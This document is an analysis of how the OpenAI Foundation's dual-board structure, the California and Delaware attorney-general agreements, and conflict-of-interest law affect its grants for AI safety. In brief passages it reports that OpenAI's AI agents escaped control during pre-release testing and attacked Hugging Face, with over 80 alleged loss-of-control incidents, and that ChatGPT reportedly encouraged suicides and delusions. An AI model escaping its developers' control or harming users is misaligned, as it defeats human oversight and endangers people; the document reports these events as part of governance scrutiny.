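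The Foundation would also give up any later growth in the shares it sold. *$1 billion is not enough* argues for faster spending, and a commenter replied that many grantees would rather have $10,000 in six years than $100 today. That assumes very generous growth, since OpenAI would have to be worth about $50 trillion for the Foundation's shares to rise a hundredfold from their October 2025 price. Waiting is also riskier for AI safety than for most causes, because the research may come too late.

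A deadline alone would leave the same directors choosing the grants. They could meet the deadline by spending the whole $10 billion on medical research, without funding a single test of an OpenAI model.

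## The case for keeping the structure under attorney general supervision

Some people consider the shared board tolerable as long as state officials watch it closely and OpenAI keeps the promises it made to get the restructuring through. The attorneys general of California and Delaware took this position in October 2025, when they chose not to object. Not For Private Gain takes it more reluctantly.

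In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said that after investigating for a year and a half, his office had won concessions ensuring that OpenAI would use charitable assets for their intended purpose and would prioritise safety. Delaware's attorney general, Kathleen Jennings, told the press that her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom" if the public interest required it.

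On this view, the nine directors can sit on both boards without being trusted completely, because a public official can demand information from them and sue if they betray the charity. Todor Markov, a former OpenAI employee, said in Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era* that the Foundation directors' fiduciary duty to the mission, which the attorneys general can enforce, partly offsets the overlap between the boards.

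### Better than the first plan

Not For Private Gain had urged both states to block the restructuring. One of its organisers, Page Hedley, worked at OpenAI in 2017 and 2018. In Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), Hedley and three colleagues still considered the result contrary to OpenAI's mission but called it "a substantial improvement" on OpenAI's first proposal.

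Under the first plan, from December 2024, the nonprofit would have lost control of the company. It would have hired its own leaders and staff to fund health care, education and science, but the plan didn't list AI safety among those causes. Press reports put the nonprofit's proposed stake at about $30 billion, which the coalition estimated at between 9% and 19% of the company. The final deal gave the nonprofit 26%, and OpenAI added AI resilience to the causes the nonprofit would fund.

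The final deal is therefore better, at least on paper, for anyone who mainly wants money for AI safety. But the first plan would have created a charity entirely separate from the company, which is what many critics of the shared board want.

The coalition called the Foundation's plans laudable if carried out well, but like other critics it expected conflicts of interest, above all in the AI resilience programme. It also worried about the warrant, which pays off only if the share price rises a lot and so gives the nonprofit a reason to favour speed when caution might serve the public better.

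The coalition also noted that the company's charter lets shareholders remove company directors by a two-thirds vote, up to a third of the board in any twelve months. Other shareholders could in principle use this power to remove a dual director who backed a grant that hurt the company from the company's board, though not from the Foundation's. The Foundation's own 26% would make such a vote hard to win.

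### What the California memorandum requires

The California Attorney General's Office (2025) negotiated most of the memorandum's 28 clauses to protect the nonprofit's control of the company and the safety of its models. A few clauses also affect grants, mostly indirectly.

Clauses 5 and 6 restate the directors' fiduciary duty and require them to see that the Foundation carries out its charitable purpose. These clauses add little to existing law, but a breach of duty would now also break an agreement with the state.

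Clause 16 requires "robust" governance guidelines and conflict-of-interest policies across the OpenAI enterprise, which presumably includes the Foundation. It does not define "robust" or require OpenAI to publish the policies. The clause also requires three committees made up only of independent directors, but all three belong to the company, and none handles grants.

Under clause 17 the company, not the Foundation, must publish a report at least once a year that demonstrates its progress toward the mission. The company could describe the Foundation's grants in the report, since the two share a mission, but it could also fill the report with its own products and research.

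The restructuring's first year ended in late October 2026. By early December, OpenAI did not seem to have published any report that it presented as meeting this clause. The clause sets no date for the first report, so OpenAI could argue that it still has time. Delaware requires the same report, so either state could ask for it.

Clause 18 is probably the most useful for overseeing grants. Besides the twice-yearly meetings with the Foundation's Mission & Strategy Committee, senior people from the company must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter. OpenAI must work with the office on an agenda and give it timely information about operations and progress towards the mission. Bonta's staff could therefore ask how much the Foundation has spent on AI resilience, which proposals the board turned down, and why. But the clause does not require them to ask, and neither side has to publish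 the answers.

Clause 19 requires 21 days' notice of four kinds of event, such as a change of control of the company. The Foundation could freeze its grants or award $10 billion to a single recipient without giving notice. It could also sell ordinary shares to pay for grants without notice, unless the sale amounted to a change of control. Clause 20 lets the attorney general hire outside experts at the Foundation's expense, but only to review an event that requires notice. If Bonta wanted expert advice on whether the Foundation was neglecting AI safety, his office would have to pay for it.

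Clause 24 sends disputes about the memorandum to the Superior Court in San Francisco. Only the attorney general and the nonprofit are parties to the memorandum, so a research group whose application failed could not rely on it.

Clauses 13, 14 and 21 cover the company's services to the Foundation, Foundation-only directors, and directors' training. They may influence who works on grants and who votes on them, but not what the Foundation must fund.

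No clause sets an amount for grants, a deadline for paying them, a share for AI safety or a procedure for choosing recipients. Clause 12 comes closest to a commitment on safety spending. It requires OpenAI to "continue to undertake measures" to reduce the risks of AI to teenagers and others, but the company could meet that requirement by changing ChatGPT, without the Foundation spending anything.

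Taylor announced the $25 billion commitment the day after OpenAI and Bonta's office signed the memorandum. Under clause 25, the memorandum contains all the terms the parties agreed on, and no other understanding about its subject is binding. Bonta therefore could not enforce the commitment as one of the memorandum's terms.

Bonta might have a narrower argument, because clauses 22 and 28 make his non-objection depend on the accuracy of what OpenAI told his office during the review. If OpenAI described its grant plans to his staff and never intended to carry them out, he could argue that he had relied on false information. Whether OpenAI did so is not public. Even if he won, a court would be reluctant to undo a restructuring after investors had put in billions of dollars, so he would more likely use the argument to negotiate a settlement.

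Under clause 27, the memorandum ends only if both parties agree in writing, so the Foundation cannot end it on its own. But a later attorney general who was friendlier to OpenAI could agree to end it, and the clause does not require a court's approval.

### Delaware's conditions

Delaware's attorney general legally represents the people a nonprofit is meant to benefit. In OpenAI's case that means "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Attorney General Jennings began reviewing OpenAI's plans in October 2024 and hired the investment bank Moelis & Company as an independent financial adviser.

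She had three aims: to put the safety mission ahead of the company's financial interests, to keep the nonprofit in control, and to make sure the deal treated the nonprofit fairly. She defined fair treatment by how much money and access to technology the nonprofit received, rather than by what it would do with the money. Her office's announcement lists eight commitments from OpenAI, none of which concerns grants.

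Delaware's full list is longer than the one in the announcement and closely matches California's. Not For Private Gain pairs Delaware's paragraphs with the California clauses on directors' duties, conflict policies, public reports, meetings and advance notice. The most obvious difference is that California also had OpenAI agree to keep both headquarters in the state.

Having two supervisors is useful because one can act if the other loses interest. Jennings also has less reason than Bonta to worry about the local economy. The California memorandum begins with several paragraphs about OpenAI's jobs, tax revenue and growth in the state, which have little to do with whether a charity spends its money well. But since the two states asked for much the same things, Delaware's supervision does not fill the gap on grants.

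### Five indicators for the first year

Not For Private Gain thought that OpenAI's conduct might matter more than the legal terms. In November 2025 it published five indicators to track over the following year. OpenAI has clearly met only one, the appointment of a new independent director.

1. Dual directors should take their dual loyalties seriously. The coalition wanted them always to know which organisation they were acting for, and encouraged OpenAI to report publicly on how they managed this. If it proved too difficult, the board should recognise the problem and fix it. OpenAI has since added two more dual directors, Vélez and Vince. The appointments don't prove that anyone has confused the two roles, but OpenAI does not seem to have published anything that would let an outsider check.

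2. The Foundation should appoint a new, independent director with relevant expertise. Christiano fits the description well, although he used to work at OpenAI. The appointment fits the memorandum slightly less well. Clause 14 requires a "current" Foundation director to serve only on the Foundation's board, which could mean that an existing director had to leave the company's board. That would have reduced the number of dual directors by one. Delaware asked only for two directors without company seats, and Bonta does not appear to have objected to a newcomer.

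3. The Foundation should appoint an independent and qualified chief executive. The coalition ruled out Sam Altman, who runs the company. It wanted someone with the expertise to oversee the company's decisions on safety and security, so even an ideal candidate might know little about grantmaking. The post was still empty in September 2026.

4. The Safety and Security Committee should have enough resources. The coalition thought it unrealistic for part-time directors alone to oversee a company with thousands of employees, and wanted the committee to have full-time staff and outside experts. OpenAI does not seem to have disclosed how many staff it has. In the *OpenAI Report Card*, critics repeated the coalition's doubts and wrote that the memorandum requires the Foundation to staff the committee properly. In fact the memorandum gives the committee powers but no staff or budget.

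5. OpenAI should be more open with the public. The coalition asked for three disclosures: the financial terms of the warrant, the documents that define the committee's powers, and how OpenAI would carry out a promise in its Charter. OpenAI promised there to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that came close to building AGI first, and to help it instead. OpenAI has still not published the warrant's terms in full, and it does not seem to have made the other two disclosures.

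The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 makes the committee's resources look like a more serious problem. OpenAI's agents escaped during pre-release testing, and the committee's job includes overseeing how OpenAI develops its models. It is not clear whether the committee lacked staff, lacked information or misjudged the risk.

None of the five indicators measures grants, so the Foundation could meet them all and still give nothing to AI safety. An independent chief executive between the staff and the dual directors would probably affect grants the most.

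### Who can take the directors to court

People do not gain the right to enforce OpenAI's mission just because it is meant to benefit everyone. A laboratory that thinks the Foundation unfairly rejected its proposal generally cannot sue, and neither can a member of the public who thinks the Foundation is spending too little.

Besides the attorney general, a few other people can sometimes sue over how a charity uses its money. In some states, a charity's directors can sue their colleagues on its behalf. A donor may be able to enforce conditions attached to a gift. In California, a private person, known as a relator, can also sue in the state's name, but only if the attorney general authorises it.

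Shareholders have rights over the company but not the nonprofit, and they have little reason to demand more charitable spending.

Everyone else can ask the attorney general to act. Bloomberg Law's *Block OpenAI For-Profit Conversion, California Petitioners Urge* (2025) described the April 2025 petition to Bonta from the San Francisco Foundation and its allies as a formal step that would require him to respond. He would not have to sue. In May 2026, the EyesOnOpenAI coalition asked him to evaluate, among other things, whether the Foundation was keeping its commitments under the memorandum, according to the Economic Security Project.

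OpenAI has also appealed to the attorneys general. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Calls for Investigation Into Musk by California, Delaware* (2026) reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote to both attorneys general in April 2026. He asked them to investigate "improper and anti-competitive behavior" by Elon Musk, who was about to take OpenAI to trial.

That trial was the most ambitious attempt by anyone outside government to enforce OpenAI's charitable purpose. Musk had given the nonprofit money and could afford years of litigation. A jury rejected his lawsuit in May 2026. *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026) describes it as a $150 billion lawsuit.

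Musk lost because he sued too late, so the verdict leaves open whether outsiders can bring such a case. Obsolete reported that the judge had made clear before the trial that she could have blocked the restructuring if Musk had standing, meaning the legal right to sue over it. A donor who sued sooner might get further, but few people have given OpenAI's nonprofit enough money, on clear enough terms, to try.

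Time limits on lawsuits would also be hard to apply in a case about grants, because a failure to spend builds up slowly, while a restructuring happens on a known date. Taylor set no deadline for the $25 billion, so a court might find a lawsuit in 2028 premature and one in 2035 too late.

Musk's case helped OpenAI's critics by making internal messages and sworn testimony public. An attorney general can subpoena similar evidence but does not have to release it.

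In practice, enforcement of the Foundation's duties as a grantmaker depends almost entirely on the two attorneys general, and they too would face a difficult case because courts usually give directors wide latitude over decisions made honestly and with reasonable care. Bonta would have strong evidence of disloyalty if he found emails in which directors rejected a grant for testing models because it might hurt sales, but very little if he found only that the Foundation had spent nine-tenths of its money on health.

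Better records would make supervision easier. Not For Private Gain hoped the attorneys general would require the Safety and Security Committee to document important decisions as it made them, with evidence that it had considered only the mission. The coalition did not propose the same for grants, but if the board wrote down its reason for rejecting each AI resilience proposal, Bonta's staff could review those reasons.

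### What the attorneys general have done since

There was reason to doubt that either attorney general would challenge OpenAI. Obsolete argued that the restructuring had become as much a political question as a legal one, because both attorneys general are elected and OpenAI had become very powerful. OpenAI executives had reportedly raised the possibility of leaving California if the plan failed. After the deal, Altman wrote that he had assured Bonta that OpenAI would not threaten to leave if the state sued.

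California sued about a year later. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that the Hugging Face attack led Bonta to open a formal investigation in September 2026. He served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of that month, which he announced in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026). Delaware then served its own subpoena, according to Baker's *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (2026).

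*California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) reports that Bonta filed his lawsuit on 16 November in San Francisco Superior Court. The memorandum names the same court for disputes, but Bonta sued under California's laws against unfair competition and public nuisance (conduct that harms the community at large), not under the memorandum.

The California Attorney General alleges in the complaint that OpenAI admitted losing control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing. He also accuses it of refusing to provide details of all the incidents it knew about. He says OpenAI answered his subpoenas with a small amount of public information, some blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders.

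OpenAI can contest these allegations in court. If accurate, they are a poor sign for supervision through meetings. OpenAI had promised in clause 18 to give Bonta's office timely information about its operations, yet the office could not get what it wanted even with subpoenas. Bonta's staff might find it just as hard to learn why the Foundation had turned down a grant.

Other states have investigated too. In June 2026, a group of 42 attorneys general was looking into user safety, data practices and child protection at OpenAI, according to *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (Stan, 2026). The Florida Attorney General's Office has sued the Foundation and the company under the state's consumer-protection law.

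California and Florida are suing the Foundation as part of a business that they say harmed the public. In a charity-law case, by contrast, an attorney general would typically sue the directors for failing the Foundation, and any money recovered would go back to it. In the California case, Bonta is seeking civil penalties, and any that the Foundation had to pay would come out of money meant for charity. They would probably be small beside a stake worth more than $100 billion, but they would not improve the Foundation's grantmaking.

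Neither Bonta nor Jennings seems to have sued the Foundation's directors under charity law or publicly challenged a grant since the restructuring. This may be because they have found nothing wrong. The $25 billion commitment is only a year old, and their staff may be asking about it in private meetings.

Both offices have acted most forcefully after visible harm. In September 2025, after reports that ChatGPT had encouraged suicides and delusions, they jointly wrote to OpenAI's board that OpenAI's charitable mission required it to deploy AI safely and that they would enforce this. The Hugging Face attack then prompted the subpoenas and California's lawsuit.

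Attorneys general are much less likely to notice a failure to fund AI safety. If the Foundation turns down a good proposal for testing models, or delays it for three years, there may be no incident to investigate or victim to complain. Bonta's office would probably have to look for the problem itself, and it could begin by asking for the AI resilience figures at its next meeting with the Mission & Strategy Committee.

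## Whether directors on both boards can judge grants on their merits

Bonta and Jennings can sue directors who breach their duties to the charity, but the directors choose its grants, acting on the staff's recommendations. Most of these directors also oversee the company.

### Changes to the board since the restructuring

When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the Foundation had nine directors, and all but Zico Kolter also sat on the company's board. The other eight were Bret Taylor, Sam Altman, Adam D'Angelo, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Paul Nakasone, Adebayo Ogunlesi, Nicole Seligman and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. Summers resigned about three weeks later, on 19 November (Metz, 2025, *Larry Summers steps down from OpenAI board over Epstein ties*).

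In July 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed two finance executives to both boards: David Vélez, who founded the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, who runs the financial services company BNY. The Foundation wrote that both had strong commitments to philanthropy, in fields such as health care and education. Paul Christiano joined only the Foundation's board, in September. OpenAI does not seem to have announced any change since then.

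| Date | Change | Foundation directors | Dual directors | Foundation-only directors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 October 2025 | Restructuring | 9 | 8 | 1 |
| 19 November 2025 | Summers leaves | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| 21 July 2026 | Vélez and Vince join both boards | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| 9 September 2026 | Christiano joins the Foundation's board | 11 | 9 | 2 |

Dual directors make up a slightly smaller share of the board than they did at the restructuring, but there is one more of them.

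The directors' divided loyalty is fairly new. Before the restructuring, according to Not For Private Gain, the nonprofit's directors were responsible for managing the whole business, and profit came second to the mission.

### Clause 14 and the second Foundation-only director

Clause 14 of the California memorandum gave OpenAI a year to ensure that "at least one current NFP [nonprofit] director", besides the chair of the Safety and Security Committee, served only on the Foundation's board. The clause can be read in two ways, depending on when the director had to be "current".

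If it means a director who was already serving in October 2025, one of the dual directors had to give up a company seat. OpenAI seemed to read it that way, because its structure page said a second Foundation director would "transition to serving exclusively on the Foundation Board", which only someone with a company seat can do. If it means anyone serving when the deadline arrived, Christiano qualifies.

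Christiano clearly meets Delaware's version of the condition, which the Delaware Department of Justice worded without "current".

The stricter reading of California's clause would have changed one vote. If a dual director had left the company's board and stayed on the Foundation's, and Christiano had joined as well, the Foundation's board would now have eight dual directors and three Foundation-only directors. But a newcomer may judge some grants better than a former dual director, because the newcomer has not spent years approving the company's decisions.

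Neither state limits the number of dual directors. OpenAI could add four more next year and still comply, which would leave two Foundation-only directors on a board of fifteen.

In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) gave safety oversight as the reason for joining and did not mention grants. The statement estimated a 15% risk over three years that people catastrophically and irreversibly lose control of AI. A director who believes that will probably spend most of their available time on the company's models, but also has a strong reason to want outside safety research funded quickly.

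### Clause 21 and yearly training

Under clause 21, the company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers who know both corporate and nonprofit governance train the dual directors each year. So an employee of the company helps teach the charity's directors when to put the charity first. The outside lawyers may offset the company's influence on the training, depending on who chooses them and whom else they advise.

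The aim stated in the clause is to ensure that the directors' duties "are to the mission, not to private or other interests". That is a fair summary of their duties at the Foundation, but at the company they must also weigh shareholders' interests, except on safety and security matters. Good training would have to spend time on the decisions where the two jobs differ.

In its September 2026 review, Not For Private Gain presumed that the training had taken place but noted that nobody had publicly confirmed it. It also asked whether the Foundation's board has its own lawyers. A director who is unsure whether a concern about the company should count against a grant proposal needs advice from a lawyer who doesn't also work for the company.

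Training can teach directors which duty applies when they vote, but it can't do much about a director who knows the rule and still finds the company's concerns more persuasive. Not For Private Gain said that even informed, conscientious directors acting in good faith would find it hard to keep the two roles separate.

### Two sets of duties under Delaware law

Delaware law lets the same person sit on two boards, but that person owes each organization the full duties of a director. The leading case is *Weinberger v. UOP*, which the Delaware Supreme Court decided in 1983. A conglomerate called Signal owned just over half of UOP and wanted to buy the rest. Two directors of both companies used UOP's information to work out that any price up to $24 a share would be a good investment for Signal. They did not show their study to UOP's independent directors, and Signal paid $21.

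The court held that the deal did not meet the test of fairness. It said that directors who sit on the boards of both a parent and its subsidiary owe the same duty to each, and must do what is best for both. They can avoid this conflict by staying out of the matter completely or by having an independent group negotiate.

In the 2013 *Trados* case, which involved directors who also owed duties to investment funds, Delaware's Court of Chancery explained that owing duties to two parties creates a conflict when their interests diverge. Directors who sit on both boards therefore face a legal problem only with grants that could hurt the company.

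The rule is much simpler when a parent owns all of its subsidiary. In *Anadarko Petroleum v. Panhandle Eastern* (1988), the Delaware Supreme Court held that directors of a wholly owned subsidiary need only manage it in the interests of the parent and the parent's shareholders. If the Foundation owned the whole company, a dual director could approve a grant that drove away customers without harming any other owner, because the Foundation would bear the entire loss.

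The Foundation owned only 26% of the company at the restructuring, and may own less now. In March 2026 the company raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. Not For Private Gain calculates that if all of that money bought new shares, the Foundation's stake fell to about 22%. Other shareholders would then bear about 78% of any loss. The finance chief has told employees that the company will be publicly traded in 2027 or sooner, which would give the directors many more outside shareholders to consider.

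*Weinberger* is an imperfect guide to the Foundation's grants. The court was protecting a subsidiary's outside shareholders from its parent, whereas OpenAI's critics worry that the subsidiary's interests will sway the parent. A grant to an outside laboratory is also not a deal between the Foundation and the company. The company's shareholders would probably have a weak case against a dual director who voted for such a grant on the Foundation's board, since the Foundation has no duty to spend its money for their benefit.

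The law therefore lets dual directors approve a good grant that hurts the company, but they have less reason to fear being sued if they reject it. Shareholders can sue directors who harm the company, though they would often lose, while rejected applicants generally have no right to sue the Foundation.

### Whether the mission-only rule reaches grants

Clause 8 of the memorandum makes an exception to the usual balancing of interests. On "safety and security issues related to the OpenAI enterprise", the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The company's charter contains the same rule.

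This rule binds the company's board, and the members of the Safety and Security Committee when they do the committee's work. It does not directly govern grants, which the Foundation's board awards. The Foundation's directors already have to put the mission first when they vote on grants.

The rule may still help a dual director who is worried about the company. Suppose a laboratory seeks a grant to look for dangerous faults in OpenAI's models. If that is a safety issue related to OpenAI, the director must not put shareholders' money ahead of the mission in either role. The two duties then agree, so the director has no legal excuse for rejecting the grant to protect sales. This is probably the best legal argument that dual directors can fairly judge the grants that critics worry about most.

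The argument depends on what counts as a safety and security issue, which OpenAI has not publicly explained. The rule also leaves out some obvious conflicts. For example, Not For Private Gain criticized it for not explicitly covering lobbying. If a policy institute asked for money to campaign for stricter AI laws, directors on both boards would still have to give some weight to shareholders' interests when they dealt with the same laws at the company. A grant to study whether AI is destroying jobs would probably fall outside the rule too.

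Some evidence suggests that dual directors can put safety ahead of the company's schedule. Kolter testified in May 2026 that the Safety and Security Committee had twice formally asked for models to be delayed, and had caused other delays by asking for more information. He also said there had been no pushback. The committee includes at least two dual directors, D'Angelo and Nakasone, according to Inside Philanthropy.

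This is encouraging, but directors may find it harder to approve a grant for research critical of the company. A published report about a dangerous fault stays public and rivals can quote it, whereas a delay ends and customers may never hear why it happened. OpenAI also has not said how long the delays lasted or what caused them, so they may have done the company very little harm.

A director's general view of OpenAI could affect how they judge grants as much as any legal duty. At the same trial, Taylor was asked whether the nonprofit had staff dedicated to AI safety research. He replied that the company is the part of OpenAI that "does AI research and ensures safety", and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". This is accurate about who employs the researchers, but a chair who believes the company ensures safety may sincerely think that paying outsiders to check its work is a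 poor use of charitable money.

### A vote on a $50 million grant

Suppose an independent institute asks the Foundation for $50 million to test OpenAI's models and publish the results, however embarrassing. The staff recommend the grant, and the full board votes on it. The request is large for the Foundation, which in June 2026 was finalising a little over $130 million of AI resilience grants in total. Not For Private Gain warned in 2025 that OpenAI might be biased against this kind of testing and publication.

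OpenAI has not published the rules for such a vote. Under Delaware's default rules, which a charity can change in its charter or bylaws, more than half of the directors (at least six of the eleven) must be present, and a majority of those present must vote in favour. A director who stays in the room and abstains still counts as present, so abstaining has the same effect as voting no.

If all eleven directors attend, the grant needs six votes. Kolter and Christiano need four of the nine dual directors to join them to pass it, and they cannot block it if six dual directors support it. Their votes can therefore change the result only when four or five dual directors support the grant.

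Kolter and Christiano might have more influence on the discussion than on the vote. Kolter researches AI safety, and Christiano has written that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results", which is close to the institute's case for the money. Several of their colleagues come from finance or law and may well defer to them on whether the tests are any good. Either Kolter or Christiano could also ask that the minutes include the board's reasons for rejecting the grant.

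Some directors might have to step aside. Altman is the clearest candidate, since the institute would be testing products he is responsible for as chief executive. Five other dual directors (Taylor, D'Angelo, Ogunlesi, Vélez and Vince) have business ties to OpenAI or its market, according to Not For Private Gain. If a seat on the company's board were itself a reason to leave, all nine would have to go. Under the default rules, the results would be as follows:

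| Who leaves the room | Directors remaining | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 11 | Six votes pass the grant |
| Altman | 10 | Six votes pass the grant |
| The six dual directors with business ties | 5 | Too few directors to hold a vote |
| All nine dual directors | 2 | Too few directors to hold a vote |

Altman's departure would remove a possible vote against the grant, but the grant would still need the same number of votes. If all six directors with business ties left, the board could not act. If they stayed and abstained, the grant would still need six votes, but only five directors would be voting. So a strict approach to conflicts could block the grant even if every director without business ties supported it.

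The Foundation's board could solve this by having a committee of Kolter and Christiano decide on any grant that might seriously help or hurt the company. Delaware law allows a board to give most of its powers to a committee of one or more directors. The directors who sit on both boards could still tell the committee what they knew about the models, and none of them would have to leave either board. The committee would also resemble the independent group that the court recommended in *Weinberger*.

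Two people make a small committee, though. Christiano might have to step aside if the institute were connected to the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit he founded that works on aligning advanced AI with human interests. Kolter would then decide alone on $50 million. A third Foundation-only director, ideally with grantmaking experience, would make the arrangement much more robust.

Even if the boards were separate, a committee with no ties to the company would have a financial reason to hesitate over the grant. Suppose the institute's findings cut the company's $852 billion valuation by 0.1%, or about $850 million. Not For Private Gain's lower estimate of the Foundation's stake is about $190 billion, so the Foundation would lose about $190 million on paper, nearly four times the amount of the grant. Its directors could reasonably accept that loss.

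The board might also approve the grant with conditions, such as offering $10 million at first and requiring the institute to show OpenAI its findings 90 days before publication. Both conditions are defensible, since funders often start small and security researchers commonly give a company time to fix a fault before describing it in public. But both would also suit OpenAI, so an outsider could not easily tell whether the directors were being careful or protecting the company.

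A comparison with other grants would help. If the Foundation paid for tests of Anthropic's and Google's models without requiring a 90-day delay, but required one for tests of OpenAI's, its directors would need to explain the difference.

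## What conflict-of-interest rules catch and what they miss

Several laws apply if a director's own business could profit from a grant. Far fewer apply if the company profits and no director does, and hardly any apply if the Foundation refuses to make a grant.

Lawmakers wrote most of these rules to stop people enriching themselves at a charity's expense. The Fletcher School's *Does AI Serve Society or Shareholders* gives the basic principle that a charity's board members cannot take a share of its earnings. Critics of the OpenAI Foundation worry more about directors who protect the company without profiting personally.

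### The Foundation's own policy

The Foundation has a written conflict-of-interest policy but does not seem to have published it. OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024 reports that directors and officers must disclose potential conflicts and complete an annual disclosure form. The Audit Committee oversees the policy. This is an improvement on an earlier return, which reported only that the corporate secretary reminded directors and officers of the policy each year and answered their questions.

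Charities use the same form to explain whether they publish their conflict policies. OpenAI answered that it makes no documents public "except as required by law". The law does not require charities to publish a conflict policy, or even to have one.

The IRS, the US tax authority, offers charities a model conflict-of-interest policy. Under this policy, a director has a financial interest if they own part of, or are paid by, an organisation doing a deal with the charity. The other directors then decide whether that interest is a conflict.

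By that standard, most of OpenAI's directors would have had something to disclose in 2024 if the nonprofit had signed a contract with its own business. OpenAI reported that related organisations, rather than the nonprofit, paid the directors' fees. Taylor, D'Angelo and Desmond-Hellmann each received $140,000 for about five hours a week, and Kolter, who joined during the year, received $53,494. But the model policy covers deals with the company, so it would not cover a grant to a school that then buys ChatGPT, because the nonprofit's deal is with the school.

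The nonprofit also counted eight of its nine directors as independent that year. On the tax form, "independent" broadly means that a director is not an employee and has no significant business dealings with the charity or its related organisations. Directors can receive ordinary directors' fees and still qualify. Under OpenAI's memorandum with the California Attorney General's Office, most of the company's directors must be independent under a similar test, and the company's board decides who passes. A director can therefore be independent under both tests while helping to run the company.

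The memorandum requires "robust" policies, so OpenAI may have written a stricter one since the restructuring. The memorandum also puts the new audit committee at the company, so it is unclear who now administers the Foundation's policy.

On the tax form, charities must disclose specific dealings with insiders and give details on an attachment called Schedule L. For 2024, OpenAI reported no grants to directors or to businesses they controlled, no business deals with them and no excessive payments to them. The nonprofit was a small grantmaker that year. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) puts its grants for 2025 at about $41 million, more than five times the 2024 figure.

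### Federal taxes on dealings with insiders

Section 4958 of the federal tax code penalises insiders who get more from a public charity than they give in return, a difference called an excess benefit. An insider is anyone who had substantial influence over the charity in the previous five years, which includes every voting director. Close relatives also count, and so does any business in which insiders and their relatives together hold more than 35% of the votes.

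The typical case is an overpaid executive. Suppose a charity pays its chief executive $900,000 for work worth $500,000:

- The excess benefit is $400,000.
- The executive owes a tax of 25% of that, or $100,000, and must repay the $400,000 with interest.
- If the executive doesn't repay in time, a second tax of 200% adds $800,000.
- Directors who knowingly approved the pay can owe 10% of the excess, but no more than $20,000 between them.

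A charity can make the IRS's case much harder to prove by having people without a conflict approve the deal, comparing the price with those of similar deals, and writing down its reasons at the time. The IRS must then produce evidence that the price was unfair.

Section 4941, which applies only to private foundations, is stricter. It bans most sales, loans and leases between a foundation and its insiders, even on terms that favour the foundation. An insider who breaks the ban owes 10% of the amount involved for each year until the deal is undone, and 200% if it never is. The section also bans using the foundation's money for an insider's benefit. A company that is a foundation's main donor counts as an insider, so a corporate foundation generally can't give grants on condition that recipients buy the company's products.

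This ban does not apply to the OpenAI Foundation because it is a public charity. If the Foundation became a private foundation, according to Aprill, its control over the company would not by itself make the company an insider. The company would be an insider if it had given the Foundation enough to be a substantial contributor, or if the Foundation's insiders held more than 35% of the company's votes.

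The private benefit rule is broader and vaguer, and it covers benefits to outsiders as well as insiders. It bars a charity from serving private interests more than incidentally. In *American Campaign Academy v. Commissioner* (1989), the US Tax Court denied tax exemption to a school for political campaign workers because its training mostly benefited Republican candidates. The court did not need to find that anyone running the school had profited. Of the federal tax rules, this one best fits a grant designed to help the company. The usual penalty is loss of tax exemption, which would hurt the Foundation far more than the company.

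### Delaware's rule and California's

In March 2025, Delaware's legislature rewrote section 144 of its corporation law, which covers deals in which directors have a personal stake. Directors can protect such a deal from a court challenge if a majority of those without a stake approve it in good faith. Those directors must know the important facts, including any part an interested colleague played in starting or negotiating the deal. If most of the board has a stake, a committee of at least two disinterested directors must approve the deal or recommend it to the board.

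The new definitions go further than the tax rules in two ways. A director's stake can include avoiding a loss as well as making a gain. A director also fails the test if a close relationship with someone who has a stake would probably impair his or her judgment. A paid seat on the company's board could well be such a relationship when a grant would bring the company money or help it avoid trouble.

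The Foundation has nine dual directors, so a grant that raised this problem for all of them would need a committee. Kolter and Christiano are the only other directors, and two is the minimum for a committee. If either had a conflict, the Foundation would have to appoint another director to use this protection.

Under Section 144, directors can instead show that the deal was fair to the corporation or get approval from its disinterested shareholders. A charity has no shareholders, though it may have members who play a similar role. OpenAI reported in its 2024 return that the nonprofit's only members were its directors. Unless that has changed, the same people would vote as members and as directors.

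The law does not require these protections, but when a board skips them, its directors may have to defend the deal if an attorney general sues.

California's rules for charities incorporated there are more specific. If a director has a material financial interest in a transaction to which the charity is a party, it counts as self-dealing, and the other directors can approve it only after finding that the terms are fair and that the charity could not reasonably have got a better deal elsewhere. A milder rule covers contracts between two organisations that share directors. California also allows no more than 49% of a charity's board to be paid by the charity for other work or be related to someone who is. That limit would not affect most of OpenAI's dual directors, because it covers pay from the charity, not from a company it controls, and exempts reasonable directors' fees.

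Most of these California rules probably don't bind the Foundation directly. It is incorporated in Delaware, and courts usually apply the law of the state of incorporation to directors' duties. The California Attorney General's Office accepted this in the memorandum, which uses Delaware law to define the directors' duties of loyalty and care. Bonta can still supervise the Foundation's assets in California and sue if its directors misuse them, but he would have to rely largely on those general duties.

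### A grant to a director's business

The rules work best on a grant of the first kind, such as a hypothetical $5 million grant from the Foundation to a drug company in which one director owns shares. The Foundation can fund businesses. In 2024 it gave $500,000 to Turnio PBC, a for-profit company, for work using language models in education, health and economics. OpenAI reported no insider connection in that case.

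Under the Foundation's policy, the director would have to disclose the shares. Delaware's rule would protect the grant if at least six of the other ten directors approved it, assuming none of them had a stake. If the director held more than 35% of the votes in the drug company, tax law would also treat the grant as a deal with an insider. The company could then owe tax if the grant was larger than the value of the research it promised.

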